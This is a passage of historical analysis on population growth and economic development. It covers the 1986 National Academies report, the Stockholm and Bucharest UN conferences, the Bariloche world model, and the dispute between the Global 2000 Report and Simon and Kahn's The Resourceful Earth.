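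This assumes that people save the same share of income however many children they have, which Coale and Hoover had denied. Nathaniel Leff's comparison of countries in 1968 had supported them. Later studies mostly found a weaker effect or none, and some household surveys found that parents of large families also earned more, which left their saving about the same. The National Academies' panel judged that research had not yet made a compelling case for a link between fertility and saving.

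Population growth did not affect schools in the way planners had feared. T. Paul Schultz of Yale, a member of the National Academies' panel, found that when school-age children made up a 10 percent larger share of the population, spending per child was 11 percent lower in primary schools and 17 percent lower in secondary schools. Enrollment did not fall, but governments put more children in each class and paid teachers less. How much this harmed the children's learning is uncertain, because only three of the seven studies the panel reviewed found that more teachers per pupil clearly raised test scores. A study in India offered more direct evidence about families. It found that the birth of twins, which gives parents a child they did not plan for, lowered school enrollment among all the children in the household.

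The National Research Council's panel reasoned that a smaller workforce would earn higher wages and leave less for owners of land and capital, narrowing the gap between rich and poor. It was more guarded about jobs. Births minus deaths within cities accounted for about 60 percent of urban growth in developing countries, so lower fertility would slow that growth, but the panel did not expect a matching fall in unemployment.

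### A modest benefit

The National Academies' panel concluded overall that "slower population growth would be beneficial to economic development for most developing countries". It called this conclusion qualitative but gave one rough estimate. If labor's share of output is one-half, slowing labor force growth by one percentage point a year adds half a point to the annual growth of income per head. Over thirty years, that raises income per head by 16 percent (1.005³⁰ ≈ 1.16). The panel called the effect "comparatively modest", since the gain would be substantial but would not make a poor country rich.

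The three estimates are easy to compare because each involves population growth about one percentage point a year lower. The figure below for the 1971 report comes from continuing the report's arithmetic for thirty years.

| | What happens to total output | Income after thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Coale and Hoover, 1958 | Rises, because people save and invest more | 41 percent higher |
| Academy report, 1971 | Stays the same | 35 percent higher |
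| Academy report, 1986 | Falls, but by less than the labor force | 16 percent higher |

The panel thought policy usually mattered more than population. After China's government reformed agriculture, rural incomes rose by 15 percent a year between 1979 and 1984, and the panel thought any gain from the country's harsh limits on births was small by comparison. It supported voluntary family planning, partly because couples benefit from having the number of children they want. All such programs in developing countries together cost less than $2 billion in 1982. Where having children harms other people, the panel saw a possible case for persuasion and financial incentives, but it found drastic restrictions much harder to justify.

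By then many economists held that population growth has modest and mixed effects on development, a position known as population revisionism. Eberstadt (1986) took a stronger position than the panel, arguing in *Third World* that the size and growth of a poor country's population are seldom crucial to its prospects. Simon welcomed the Academy's report as a landmark. He wrote that it had repudiated Coale and Hoover and that its position was not far from his own.

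He was right that the panel had abandoned much of Coale and Hoover's reasoning, above all about saving, and its chapter on exhaustible resources closely matched his views. But he thought that population growth makes people worse off for some decades and better off after that. The panel rejected this argument. It agreed that growing populations prompt better markets, clearer property rights and more research, but found that these responses did not appear large enough to offset the harm to income per head. It added that governments could make the same improvements directly, for example by paying for agricultural research. The panel reported in its preface that it found "little support for either the most alarmist or the most complacent views".

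Herman Daly, the steady-state economist, criticized the report from the other side. In a 1986 review, he objected to its treatment of natural resources, especially the idea that how soon people use them up hardly matters. In the early 1990s the panel's own Academy was more worried than the panel had been, and it issued a joint statement with the Royal Society that the National Academies' *Nature and Human Society* (1997) describes as seminal. The 1986 report had little influence on the public debate. According to *Can There Be Too Much Human Capital*, an essay written after the Rio environment conference of 1992, almost everyone outside a few scholarly journals had ignored it.

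### What changed between the two reports

The membership lists give only weak support to the explanation that economists had taken the subject away from demographers. Four of the nine members of the 1986 panel worked in university economics departments, but the other five worked in population centers or in the World Bank's population department. Samuel Preston, a demographer at the University of Pennsylvania, was mainly responsible for the first draft. An oceanographer chaired the 1971 committee, and economists wrote several of its papers, including one by the same T. Paul Schultz.

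Funding and politics don't explain much of the difference between the reports either. AID paid for both. The Reagan administration had told the 1984 UN population conference that population growth was in itself neutral. The 1986 panel still concluded that slower growth was better, which a panel eager to please the administration would not have done.

The evidence had changed more. Between the early 1950s and the early 1980s, life expectancy in developing countries rose from 41 years to nearly 57, and incomes and literacy reached record levels, during the fastest population growth in history. The oil shocks had shown how much buyers would economize when prices rose. Births per woman had dropped from 6.2 to 4.1, which made the future look less alarming, but most of the slowdown in population growth since the late 1960s had happened in China. Without China, the growth rate had only fallen from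 2.5 to 2.4 percent a year.

In 1958 Coale and Hoover had to assume how families and governments would respond to more children. By 1986 economists had household surveys and school budget figures from dozens of countries and could test some of those assumptions separately, and the one about saving did not hold up well.

### Age structure

From the 1990s, economists separated births from deaths and found two opposite effects behind the lack of correlation between population growth and income growth. As the Richmond Fed explains, a population can grow because women have more children or because fewer people die. If better health adds a percentage point to the growth of income per head and higher fertility subtracts a point, a country whose population is growing for both reasons will show no net effect.

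The population's age structure also turned out to matter. When births fall, the share of children shrinks and the share of working-age people rises. If 60 people in every hundred work instead of 50, and each produces as much as before, income per head rises by a fifth. Lee and Mason call this the first demographic dividend. Lee had cochaired the 1986 panel, which knew about such effects but treated them as features of a transition. The panel itself estimated that the transition takes about seventy years.

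The 1986 report's estimate of 16 percent left most of this out, because it assumed that a lower birth rate shrinks the labor force from the start. In fact, the labor force would not shrink for about fifteen years, since the children who were not born would have been too young to work. If the 1971 arithmetic applies for those fifteen years and the 1986 panel's for the next fifteen, income per head is about 25 percent higher at the end (1.01¹⁵ × 1.005¹⁵). This figure is between the two reports' estimates, and it includes the half of Coale and Hoover's argument about dependent children but not the half about saving.

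Recent estimates are of a similar size. N-IUSSP's *Spurring economic growth through human development* summarizes research by Bloom and Khoury (2021) on low- and middle-income countries. One fewer child per woman went with income growth 2 percentage points a year faster in the short run and half a point a year faster over about 35 years. An extra half point a year for 35 years makes a country 19 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. These are associations, and countries where births fall quickly tend to be improving in other ways that are poorly measured.

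Ashraf, Weil and Wilde (2010), in *The Effect of Interventions to Reduce Fertility on Economic Growth*, avoided that problem by simulating an intervention, with separate effects for schooling, capital, parents' time, crowded land and the age of the population. In a simulation that started from conditions in Nigeria, an immediate drop of one child per woman raised output per head by about 13 percent after twenty years and 25 percent after fifty. Like Coale and Hoover's, their result depends on the estimates used for each effect, but they could draw those estimates from half a century more research.

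*Copenhagen Consensus 2012* (2012), a paper on priorities for aid, notes that spending on family planning had fallen significantly even as research of this kind was changing economists' minds about its value. The dividend ends when the large generation of workers retires and a smaller one has to support it. Until then, a country gains only if those workers find jobs, which again depends on its schools, markets and government.

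## Developing countries at Stockholm and Bucharest

The forecasts of famine and overcrowding were mostly about Asia, Africa and Latin America, but few of the forecasters lived there. Governments from those regions responded at two United Nations conferences, on the environment in Stockholm in June 1972 and on population in Bucharest in August 1974. Many rejected both the forecasters' explanation of the problem and their proposed solution, though several were already trying to reduce births at home.

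*The Limits to Growth* came out three months before the Stockholm conference. Biswas and Biswas (1984) recalled in *Complementarity Between Environment and Development Processes* that the doomsday scenarios and the Western clamor for "no-growth" alarmed countries that urgently needed to raise living standards.

### The Founex report

Maurice Strong, the Canadian official who organized the Stockholm conference, first had to persuade developing countries that it concerned them. In June 1971 he brought 27 experts to Founex, near Geneva, for nine days. They included Beckerman and Haq, who both attacked *The Limits to Growth* the following year, and Hans Landsberg of Resources for the Future.

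The panel's report, which a Sri Lankan journal later reprinted as *Fournex Report on Development & Environment*, separated environmental problems caused by poverty, such as foul water, bad housing and disease, from those caused by industry and modern farming. The panel held that the first group mattered far more in poor countries, so development was "essentially a cure". The later record mostly supports the panel on water and disease. But the panel underestimated the threat from industry, which it called more potential than actual in many developing countries. The air in Chinese and Indian cities later became some of the dirtiest in the world.

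The panel warned that rapid population growth was putting new pressure on farming systems that had lasted for centuries. The population of the developing world's major cities had quadrupled between 1920 and 1960, and the panel thought some of these cities might break down completely within ten years. But it expected the worst problems where economic development failed to keep pace with population growth, and it left policy entirely to each government.

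Much of the report was about trade and money, including the possibility that rich countries would use pollution standards to keep out imports, recycle metals they had been buying abroad, or spend aid budgets on cleaning their own rivers. Four regional seminars in Bangkok, Addis Ababa, Mexico City and Beirut strongly endorsed the report, according to the United Nations' *Development and Environment* (1971).

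### Gandhi, Brazil and China

Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, addressed the conference on 14 June. Her speech, given in full in Gandhi (1972), *Looking back at Stockholm 1972*, is famous for the question "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" She was talking about people living in and around forests, who will go on poaching and stripping the vegetation until they have another way to make a living. Down To Earth's *Stockholm syndrome* says readers have misread the line as a plea for growth first and cleaning up later. The rest of the speech supports this. Gandhi admitted that Indians had destroyed forests and wildlife, and she attacked an industrial system that designs goods to wear out. On that subject she sounded rather like Commoner, who blamed technology more than population.

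Gandhi also defended family planning. She said India was one of the few countries with an official program, and that it was making some progress, mainly in towns. But it could not succeed without education and a visible rise in living standards, she said, because "to the very poor, every child is an earner and a helper." She called it an oversimplification to blame the world's problems on population, since each additional person in a rich country consumed as much as many additional Asians, Africans or Latin Americans. Delegates from 114 countries gave her a standing ovation, according to The Hindu's *Mrs. Gandhi’s speech at the UN* (2022).

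Brazil's military government took a harder line. Miguel Ozório de Almeida, an economist and diplomat who had sat on the Founex panel, prepared its position. A memoir, CEBRI's *A sombra do apocalipse*, describes that position as correct in some respects but far more concerned with economic growth than with risks to the planet. According to *Stockholm Declaration* (2014), Brazil also objected to a draft principle under which states would tell their neighbors about projects that might harm them, and the conference referred the principle to the UN General Assembly. Brazil was then planning a huge dam at Itaipu, upstream of Argentina, so it had a practical reason to insist on sovereignty.

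According to the United Nations, Ehrlich spoke on population control at a forum in Stockholm on 9 June. The next day Tang Ke, who led the Chinese delegation, told the conference that production and technology had always grown faster than population, and that people could find new natural resources indefinitely. In the speech, printed in Peking Review's *China's Stand on the Question of Human Environment* (1972), Tang called it "wholly groundless" to think that population growth in itself causes pollution or poverty. He offered China as proof, saying its population had risen from over 500 million in 1949 to over 700 million in 1970 while its people became better off.

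This was poor evidence, because Chinese statisticians later put the 1970 population at about 830 million, and Tang left out the famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people. The famine does not support Ehrlich either, since government policy was its main cause. Tang also said that China did not approve of unchecked population growth and had always advocated family planning. China had not always done so, but it was then beginning a nationwide campaign for later marriages and smaller families. Births per woman in China fell from nearly six to under three during the 1970s.

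### The population clauses

In *The Stockholm Declaration on the Human Environment* (1973), the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn traced the declaration's wording on population through several drafts. American diplomats had proposed in 1971 to say that "excessive population growth can defeat man's efforts to preserve the earth's environment". Brazil, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia opposed this sentence, arguing that some countries needed more births and that each government should decide for itself. Argentina would accept it only if it applied to "certain regions". India, Iran, Costa Rica and Cyprus sided with the United States, Japan and the Netherlands in wanting the declaration to address population, so the poorer countries were already split.

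Brazil and four other developing countries then drafted a compromise stating that population growth could hinder the fight against poverty in some areas, while other areas had too few people for an efficient economy. At Stockholm, the Chinese delegation proposed its own text, and the conference adopted most of it. The final preamble acknowledges that population growth "continuously presents problems" for the environment and calls for adequate policies "as appropriate", then declares that "of all things in the world, people are the most precious."

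Principle 16 of the declaration endorses "demographic policies", a phrase the drafters chose because many countries would not accept "population control". Governments were to apply such policies where population growth was likely to harm the environment or development, or where having too few people held back development. The policies had to respect basic human rights, and the government concerned had to consider them appropriate. Sohn read the human rights condition as ruling out compulsory sterilization and bans on contraceptives. However, the declaration was not legally binding, and it left each government to judge its own policies.

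### The plan of action at Bucharest

The Bucharest conference was the first UN population conference where delegates represented governments; experts had attended the earlier ones, in 1954 and 1965, as individuals. Officials from 136 states came to negotiate a World Population Plan of Action. In its draft, the UN secretariat treated population growth as a problem that governments could act on directly. It suggested reducing high birth rates and set 1985 as the deadline for offering family planning to everyone who wanted it. The United States hoped to add a world goal of replacement-level fertility, about two children per couple, by 2000.

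Algeria and Argentina led the opposition to the draft, supported by China, most of the Soviet bloc, the Vatican and a number of African and Latin American states, which had little else in common. Algeria had spent the spring campaigning at the UN for a New International Economic Order, meaning better prices for raw materials and more control over foreign companies, and its delegates saw population targets as a distraction from that. An Algerian delegate quoted by Eberstadt said the aim was to restore "the paramountcy of development". Argentina's government wanted a larger population and had restricted the sale of contraceptives a few months before. A Chinese delegate called the Third World's large population "an important condition for the fight against imperialism". The Vatican objected to contraception itself.

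The coalition got the 1985 deadline removed, and the conference did not adopt the American goal for 2000. The final plan still mentioned that the birth rate in developing countries might fall from 38 per thousand to 30 by 1985, but only as a projection. Countries that considered their birth rates harmful were "invited to consider setting quantitative goals" of their own. The delegates wrote that the basis for solving population problems was "above all, socio-economic transformation" and that population policy was the sovereign right of each nation. They urged rich countries to look at their own consumption. They also affirmed that couples and individuals have a right to decide how many children to have and to obtain the means to do so, a provision that supporters of family planning could use. Every state present except the Vatican accepted the plan.

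Karan Singh, India's minister of health and family planning, coined the slogan people remember from Bucharest, "development is the best contraceptive." It suited the mood of the conference, but Singh was running the world's oldest national family planning program and had no plans to end it. Indonesia, South Korea, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Egypt and Tunisia also had programs, and Mexico, which had reversed its policy in 1972, was promoting smaller families. These governments saw development and contraception as parts of the same task.

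The most surprising speech came from John D. Rockefeller III, who had founded the Population Council in 1952 to promote research and family planning abroad, and had chaired the American population commission of 1972. He told a parallel meeting in Bucharest that he no longer thought family planning programs were enough on their own. He now believed population policy made sense only as part of a country's wider development, with much more attention to the position of women. He still wanted birth rates to fall, but had changed his mind about how to achieve it. Much of the quarrel between India and the United States was also about means.

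### Fertility, consumption and sovereignty

The delegates mixed several objections that need different kinds of evidence. Singh's slogan was an empirical claim, and the demographic transition gave it good support. Gandhi had given one reason for it, that contraceptives make little difference to parents who want many children to help them earn a living. But the link between income and births is loose. Eberstadt pointed out that, by World Bank figures, Zimbabwe had about twice Sri Lanka's output per head and about twice its birth rate.

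Bangladesh became the most important exception. In 1986 Eberstadt saw no sign that its families, which had about six children each, were getting smaller, and he doubted that its government could reach its target of 2.5 by 2000. In 2000 fertility was slightly over three, though the country was still very poor. In 1977, health workers in the Matlab area had begun bringing contraceptives to women's homes in about half the villages. By the mid-1990s fertility in those villages was roughly a sixth lower than in the others. Family planning can therefore work before a country has developed very far. Fertility also fell a long way in the villages without the extra visits, so the program does not explain the whole decline.

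The complaint about consumption was a matter of fairness as well as arithmetic. *The Limits to Capitalist Growth*, by three American-based scientists on the radical left (Jhirad, Lowe and Strigini 1975), gave the usual figures that the United States had 6 percent of the world's people and used 30 to 40 percent of its resources. On those figures, the average American used between 7 and 10 times as much as the average person elsewhere. The American population was growing by about 2 million a year, so its growth added as much demand as 14 to 20 million average people elsewhere. India was growing by only about 13 million a year, and most of those people would use much less than the average.

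This argument is strong for oil, metals and the atmosphere, which everyone shares. It applies less to farmland, schools and wells, which a growing population must divide among more people however little Americans consume. It also did little to answer Ehrlich, who had made the same comparison and concluded that Americans in particular should have fewer children.

Fear of outside control was harder to rebut. President Johnson had claimed in the 1960s that five dollars spent on family planning would do more for many poor countries than a hundred dollars of development aid, which sounded like a reason to cut the aid. By the time of Bucharest, some prominent Americans were discussing "triage", a term from battlefield medicine for leaving hopeless cases to die. A reporter asked Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, whether he was proposing to cut Asia adrift. "That's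 what I was saying, gently," he replied. Jhirad and colleagues quote his reply and add that Forrester had also recently advocated an "ethic of triage".

Delegates at Stockholm and Bucharest had treated national sovereignty and individual rights as a single defense against foreign pressure, but the worst coercion of the following years came from sovereign governments acting on their own people. In 1976, after Gandhi had suspended civil liberties, Singh announced that India could not wait for education and economic development to bring births down. Officials with quotas to fill carried out about 8 million sterilizations in a year, and by Eberstadt's account hundreds of thousands of people had not consented. Voters removed Gandhi from office in 1977. China began limiting most urban couples to one child around 1980.

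### The Bariloche model

Argentine researchers built a model based on the objections. Amílcar Herrera, a geologist, led the work at the Fundación Bariloche, a research foundation. The project grew out of a 1970 meeting in Rio de Janeiro where Latin American scholars discussed an early version of the MIT team's work. Herrera's group thought the MIT modelers were worrying about a future catastrophe while most of humanity was already living in one. The group designed its Latin American World Model to find out whether the world could meet everyone's basic needs, and how soon.

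Nordhaus heard the group present its results in Austria in October 1974, between his two papers on the MIT models. In *World Modelling from the Bottom Up* (Nordhaus 1975), he praised the group for looking at the world "from the bottom of the economic ladder". He also found its politics radical. The same year, Jhirad and colleagues counted the group among the representatives of capitalist interests.

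World2 and World3 trace what happens if people go on behaving in certain ways. The Bariloche model instead chooses how to divide labor and capital among food, housing, education, other consumption and investment, so as to get the highest score each year. The score is

life expectancy × (1 + q)

where q is zero until everyone's basic needs are met, and after that is the share of output left for other consumption. Basic needs meant at least 3,000 calories a day, twelve years of school for 98 percent of children and a house of fifty square meters for each family. If life expectancy is 60 and other consumption takes 42 percent of output, the minimum that the model allows, meeting the basic needs raises the score from 60 to about 85.

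The group estimated its birth and death rates from data on more than 100 countries, so in its model population growth slows as living conditions improve. It looked separately at minerals, energy and pollution and concluded that they would raise costs without setting absolute limits, so the economic part of the model leaves them out. The group assumed no further technical progress, to be on the safe side. These were the results that it presented or ran at the meeting:

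| Assumptions | Developed countries and Latin America | Africa and Asia |
|---|---|---|
| No aid, no technical progress | Keep growing until needs are met | Grow at first, then decline |
| Aid worth 2 percent of rich countries' output | Much the same | Follow Latin America's path |
| Technical progress at the American rate of 1889–1953, no aid | Meet basic needs quickly | Meet basic needs quickly |

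In the first run, living standards in Africa and Asia improve for a while, but too little to bring births down. Population keeps growing by about 2.5 percent a year until the land runs out, and then people get poorer. The group rejected neo-Malthusian politics, but its model produced a neo-Malthusian collapse in these two regions, which makes it hard to see the model as a simple refutation of *The Limits to Growth*. In Latin America, which starts out richer, population growth slows to 0.5 percent by 2020. The group's main conclusion was that aid equal to half of what rich countries were spending on arms could move Africa and Asia onto the better path.

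The third run was added because Nordhaus and others at the meeting objected to the assumption about technology. In that run, no aid was needed. Nordhaus concluded that the forecasts were at the very least unstable, and possibly far too gloomy about poor countries. He also objected to calling an assumption "conservative" without saying how likely it was, and asked how likely it was that the world would see no technical change for fifty years. He argued that modelers should give each uncertain number a range of probabilities and work out the resulting range of outcomes. He admitted that such a test would cost too much for models with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and took this as a sign that they were too big to evaluate.

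His other main criticism was that the model optimizes only one year ahead. A society with a fixed stock of food that could feed it for decades would eat everything now and starve later if it cared only about this year's life expectancy. The Bariloche runs avoided this because the group had required investment to stay between 21 and 25 percent of output until basic needs were met. Nordhaus could find no ethical or economic reason for this rule, which provided for later years when the score itself should have done so. He also thought the score favored a long but miserable life over a slightly shorter and better one.

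Like many speakers at Bucharest, the group wanted rich countries to stop growing. Its model did not support this. In the model, regions do not trade, and aid is a fixed share of rich countries' output, so aid rises when they grow. Aid would more than triple in thirty years if rich countries grew 4 percent a year, but would not rise if they stopped growing.

Nordhaus called the model "incomplete" and did not think anyone could take it very seriously yet as a description of the world economy or a guide to policy. But he considered it "a significant improvement" on the *Limits to Growth* models, chiefly because the group had estimated its population equations from data. He wrote that ignoring the demographic transition was the essential reason for the earlier models' pessimism, a criticism that again applies more to World2 than to World3.

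Herrera's group published a revised version in 1976 as *Catastrophe or New Society?* It concluded that all of humanity could reach an adequate standard of living in little more than a generation, and that the only foreseeable physical limit was a local shortage of farmland in Asia. Asia seems to have come closest to the third run since then, with rising incomes and falling births, although rich countries gave far less than 2 percent of their output in aid. Latin America's population growth had dropped below 1 percent by 2020. Sub-Saharan Africa's was still about 2.5 percent, as in the first run, but the collapse in that run had not occurred.

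### Mexico City, 1984

When governments met again, in Mexico City in August 1984, many had changed their positions. By the mid-1980s more than forty developing countries were preparing or carrying out plans to shape their populations, and Eberstadt estimated that about three-quarters of the people in poorer regions lived under such governments. He thought their leaders were acting more on faith than on evidence. Mexico's own population growth had slowed from an estimated 3.6 percent a year to 2.3 percent within ten years of its change of policy. African governments, many of which had been unenthusiastic or hostile at Bucharest, had agreed at a meeting in Tanzania that January to make family planning more widely available.

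Few of these governments had come to expect a collapse. They had new census figures, crowded cities and, after the debt crisis of 1982, very little money, and family planning was cheap. The Bucharest plan had probably made the change easier, because a government could now present its program as part of its own development policy.

The United States had moved the other way. Its delegation, led by the former senator James Buckley, told the conference that population growth was "a neutral phenomenon" and that government control of economies had turned it into a problem. Julian Simon's work had helped shape this view. Tang Ke had said much the same at Stockholm, except that he expected socialism to provide for the extra people and Buckley expected markets to. Tang's government was by then punishing couples for having a second child. The Americans announced that they would stop funding foreign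 organizations that performed or promoted abortion.

Most delegates did not accept the American argument. They kept the Bucharest principle that population policy belongs within development, but also called on governments to make family planning universally available "as a matter of urgency". Ten years earlier, the coalition at Bucharest had struck out a deadline for doing so.

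## Simon and Kahn's reply to the Global 2000 Report

President Carter ordered the *Global 2000 Report* in May 1977, a month after telling Americans that oil was running out. He gave the State Department and the Council on Environmental Quality, his environmental advisers, one year to study how the world's population, resources and environment would change by 2000. They took three years, drew on eleven other agencies, including the CIA, and published the results in July 1980. In *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), the economist Julian Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn replied that most trends were the opposite of those the report described. Both books made claims about 2000, which has now passed, so their accuracy is easier to check than World3's.

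### Thirteen agencies without a common model

The organizers relied on the forecasts and computer models that federal agencies already used. Marion Clawson, a resource economist, described the process in Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century*. The agencies had six weeks to produce first drafts. A small group of outside experts, mostly from the environmental movement, then spent a weekend with the forecasters looking for inconsistencies, and the agencies had two months to revise their figures. The study's staff further adjusted some projections without explaining what they had changed.

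The agencies' models had not been designed to work together, and *Major Global Modeling Studies* lists some of the contradictions. The economic projections assumed that wheat would become 0.6 percent cheaper each year after inflation, while the food projections had its price rising by 2.1 percent a year. Over twenty years, those rates would result in a price drop of 11 percent or a rise of about 50 percent. The population forecasters expected birth rates to fall because poor countries would keep developing, but the economic forecasters expected some of those countries to make little or no progress. Each model could also use unlimited oil and water, so the same barrel of oil could be counted three times, as fuel for cars, fuel for power plants and raw material for plastic.

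The study's staff acknowledged these problems, reporting that the government could not give the president consistent projections and that no single figure deserved a high probability. They still thought the general findings were right, and even too mild, because the models had almost no feedback through which environmental damage could reduce harvests or incomes. The staff criticized the agencies' projections so thoroughly in the last part of a chapter on environmental consequences that Clawson wondered why they had published the projections.

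### The projections and the summary

The Global 2000 Report projected that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. A University of Chicago team, at the request of the US aid agency AID, projected 5.88 billion. The actual population in 2000 was about halfway between the two projections. The report also projected that world income per head would rise by 53 percent, but that some countries in Africa and South Asia would gain little or become poorer. Food per head would rise by 15 percent worldwide but fall by 19 percent in Central Africa, and food prices would at least double, adjusted for inflation. World oil production would peak before the end of the century.

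The Global 2000 Report's forecasts for nature were gloomier. It predicted that the world would go on losing 18 to 20 million hectares of forest a year and that poorer countries would lose 40 percent of their forests by 2000. It also predicted that between half a million and 2 million species would die out. Clawson found much lower estimates of forest loss in one of the report's footnotes, including one of 10 to 12 million hectares a year for the tropics. He saw no explanation of why the staff had preferred their higher figure.

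Few people read the 766 pages of technical material, and most knew the report through its 48-page summary, which opened with the warning that the world of 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable ecologically. Clawson pointed out that the detailed projections were less grim. They showed food per head rising even in the worst of the report's three food scenarios, and life expectancy in poorer countries rising by 18 percent. *Newsweek* turned the report into a story about a desolate planet slowly dying. *Time*'s "A presidential panel finds the global outlook extremely bleak" was more measured, and mentioned that 17 environmental organizations had praised the report but thought it might be too optimistic.

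### Simon's article in Science

Simon had started attacking such forecasts a month before the report came out. In the *Science* article *Resources, Population, Environment*, Simon (1980) argued that the evidence contradicted the widespread bad news about these subjects. He said the world's farmland was increasing, food and energy were becoming less scarce, and basic measures of the American environment were improving. He also saw no sign in the aggregate data that population growth lowers living standards in the long run, though the Academy's 1986 panel later showed how such data can hide real harm.

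*Science* printed critical letters in December, including one from Ehrlich, Holdren and two colleagues. By then Simon and Ehrlich had agreed to bet on metal prices.

### The rewritten paragraph

Simon and Kahn opened *The Resourceful Earth* by quoting the report's summary and then reprinting it with most of its claims reversed. In their version, the world of 2000 would be "less crowded (though more populated)" and cleaner, with a more stable natural environment and a smaller risk of shortages. Kahn died the year before the book was published. The University of Oregon's *Notes on Julian L. Simon and Herman Kahn*, a hostile summary for a course on political thought, goes through their arguments claim by claim.

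Simon and Kahn relied mainly on long trends. They wrote that the cost of almost every natural resource had fallen over the whole of recorded history, and they regarded the price rises of the 1970s as a brief interruption of that fall. Simon liked to measure cost in working time, and noted that an hour's wages in the United States had bought more and more copper, wheat and oil since 1800. They also pointed to people living longer and eating more.

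A long record is a sensible check on forecasts made during a crisis, but only if the cause of the trend continues. Copper became cheaper because mining companies make money by finding better ways to extract it. Nobody was making money by removing carbon dioxide from the air, so the history of copper prices couldn't be used to predict the climate.

Some of Simon and Kahn's reversals of the report's conclusions depended on new definitions. They argued that a larger population would be less crowded because people would have bigger homes and better roads. They wrote of ecological stability and vulnerability to disruption that "we have no idea how one would measure them directly," yet they predicted that the world would become more ecologically stable.

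Simon and Kahn's optimism was also conditional. They thought no natural limit would stop human life from improving indefinitely, but they worried about political obstacles, including public fear of nuclear power. They could therefore blame governments whenever conditions got worse. Simon had already blamed governments for Africa's falling food production per head, and the 1986 Academy panel partly agreed with him. But explaining setbacks this way makes the forecast harder to refute.

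### The Heritage Foundation and Lindsey Grant

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, sponsored the study that became *The Resourceful Earth*. In May 1983 it also published Simon's paper *The "Global 2000" Juggernaut*, which attacked the Global 2000 Report and the coalition of environmental and population groups that had formed around it. Several members of Congress wanted a permanent office to coordinate such forecasts. Simon thought the office would centralize power dangerously and crowd out independent researchers.

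In his paper, Simon also ridiculed the World Wildlife Fund for saying that a species disappeared every ten minutes, or about 52,560 a year. He wrote that there was scientific evidence for only one a year and that the Fund was therefore wrong by 5,256,000 percent. The Fund's figure was speculative, but Simon's was almost certainly far too low because it came from known extinctions. Biologists had not yet named most of the insects in tropical forests, so a species could easily die out there without anyone recording it.

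In *Half-Truths and Consequences*, a later Heritage paper, Moore (1985) tried to measure the harm the report had done. Moore cited the agricultural economist Gale Johnson, who believed that its forecast of rising food prices had helped persuade Congress to fix high price supports for farmers in 1981. The supports encouraged costly overproduction. Moore gave the forecast as 5 percent a year from 1970 to 2000, which would have more than quadrupled prices. The report had forecast a doubling, which takes only 2.3 percent a year. Moore exaggerated the error, but food prices did fall.

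Lindsey Grant, who had coordinated the State Department's work on the report, answered Simon in "The Cornucopian Fallacies", which *The Futurist* printed alongside Simon's "Life on Earth Is Getting Better, Not Worse" in August 1983. RAIN's *Global Resources* (1984), which took Grant's side, recommended his essay for its critique of Simon's and Kahn's assumptions and methods. In a passage quoted in a 2001 mailing-list post, Grant responded to Simon's confidence that companies would find more oil by digging deeper and pumping faster. He wondered why oil geologists had not thought of that while American production and reserves were falling.

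The question was fair in 1983, decades before hydraulic fracturing revived American output. Simon had predicted that someone would find a way, but he could not have said how or when, which a government planning its energy supply for the 1990s needed to know.

### Congress's assessment of the modeling

In *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) compared the *Global 2000 Report* with World3, the Bariloche model and two others, without trying to confirm or disprove their forecasts. It found that the five studies, despite their different methods, mostly agreed on some broad conclusions. Population and physical capital could not grow forever on a finite planet, but there was no physical or technical reason why everyone's basic needs could not be met. Food shortages in regions such as South Asia were far more likely than a global collapse.

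OTA criticized the report most harshly for the contradictions between the agencies' models. It concluded that the report was not an adequate basis for detailed policy recommendations, though it was the most comprehensive and consistent set of projections the government had produced. OTA attributed many of the faults to agency analysts who specialized narrowly and exchanged little information, and to senior officials who often had no confidence in models. It therefore suggested ways to improve the government's modeling, whereas Simon wanted the government to do less of it.

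OTA also reviewed newer projections and thought they gave "even less reason for optimism". The revised population figure was about 6.16 billion, 3 percent lower than the original and nearly right. The revised outlook for farming and economic growth was worse, largely because oil had become so expensive in 1979. Like the original report, the update wrongly assumed that recent high prices would last, and oil prices collapsed in 1986.

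### The claim about economists

In his Heritage paper, Simon wrote that "almost all economists, agricultural economists, and statisticians" who had examined the report considered it fatally flawed. He was campaigning against the report at the time, and he cited only four works to support this claim, none of them a survey of economists: one of his own, one by Kahn and a co-author, one by the microbiologist and environmentalist René Dubos, and Clawson's review.

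Clawson was the most independent of the four, although he later contributed to *The Resourceful Earth*. He called the report "seriously flawed" and many of its conclusions unwarranted, but "not egregiously bad" as a first attempt at an enormous task. He thought it had identified real problems that the public needed to know about. Many economists would have shared his complaint about the assumption of unchanged policies, since governments usually abandon policies that produce bad results.

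Some other evidence also suggests a poor reception. The physicist Philip Abelson wrote in a *Science* editorial that the report revealed more about how the federal government worked than about the future of the world. Johnson disputed its food forecasts, but he too wrote for *The Resourceful Earth*. On the other side, Simon's own paper lists Hans Landsberg, the Resources for the Future economist who had been at Founex, as a member of a committee that Simon considered part of the "Global 2000 movement". Moore mentions a 1982 survey in which most of the federal officials questioned shared the report's outlook, though they were not necessarily economists.

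The published reviews show that several economists who examined the report found serious faults in it, but not what proportion of economists agreed. Critics could also reject the report's methods without accepting Simon and Kahn's forecasts.

### The two books against the year 2000

*Neo-Malthusians and Cornucopians put to the test* (Chenoweth and Feitelson, 2005) compared both books with conditions in 2000. They concluded that the *Global 2000 Report* had been too pessimistic overall, while *The Resourceful Earth* had been more accurate in expecting many basic measures of human life to keep improving. They thought neither book had dealt adequately with people's capacity to adapt. Later statistics on the books' main claims also favor *The Resourceful Earth*, with some important exceptions.

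| Subject | *Global 2000* | *The Resourceful Earth* | Situation in 2000 | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6.35 billion | Lower than such estimates | About 6.1 billion | *Resourceful Earth*, slightly |
| World income per head | Up 53 percent from 1975 | Up | Up 40 to 50 percent | Both |
| Food per head in poorer countries | Up 9 percent from 1970 | Up | Up about 25 percent | *Resourceful Earth* |
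| Food prices after inflation | At least double | Fall | Lower than in 1970 | *Resourceful Earth* |
| Oil | Output peaks before 2000, prices rise | Prices fall | Output still growing, prices below 1980 | *Resourceful Earth* |
| Forests | 18–20 million hectares lost a year | Much slower loss in the tropics | Over 9 million hectares lost a year | *Resourceful Earth* |
| Farmland | Up 4 percent | Recent growth of 16 percent | Up about 5 percent | *Global 2000* |
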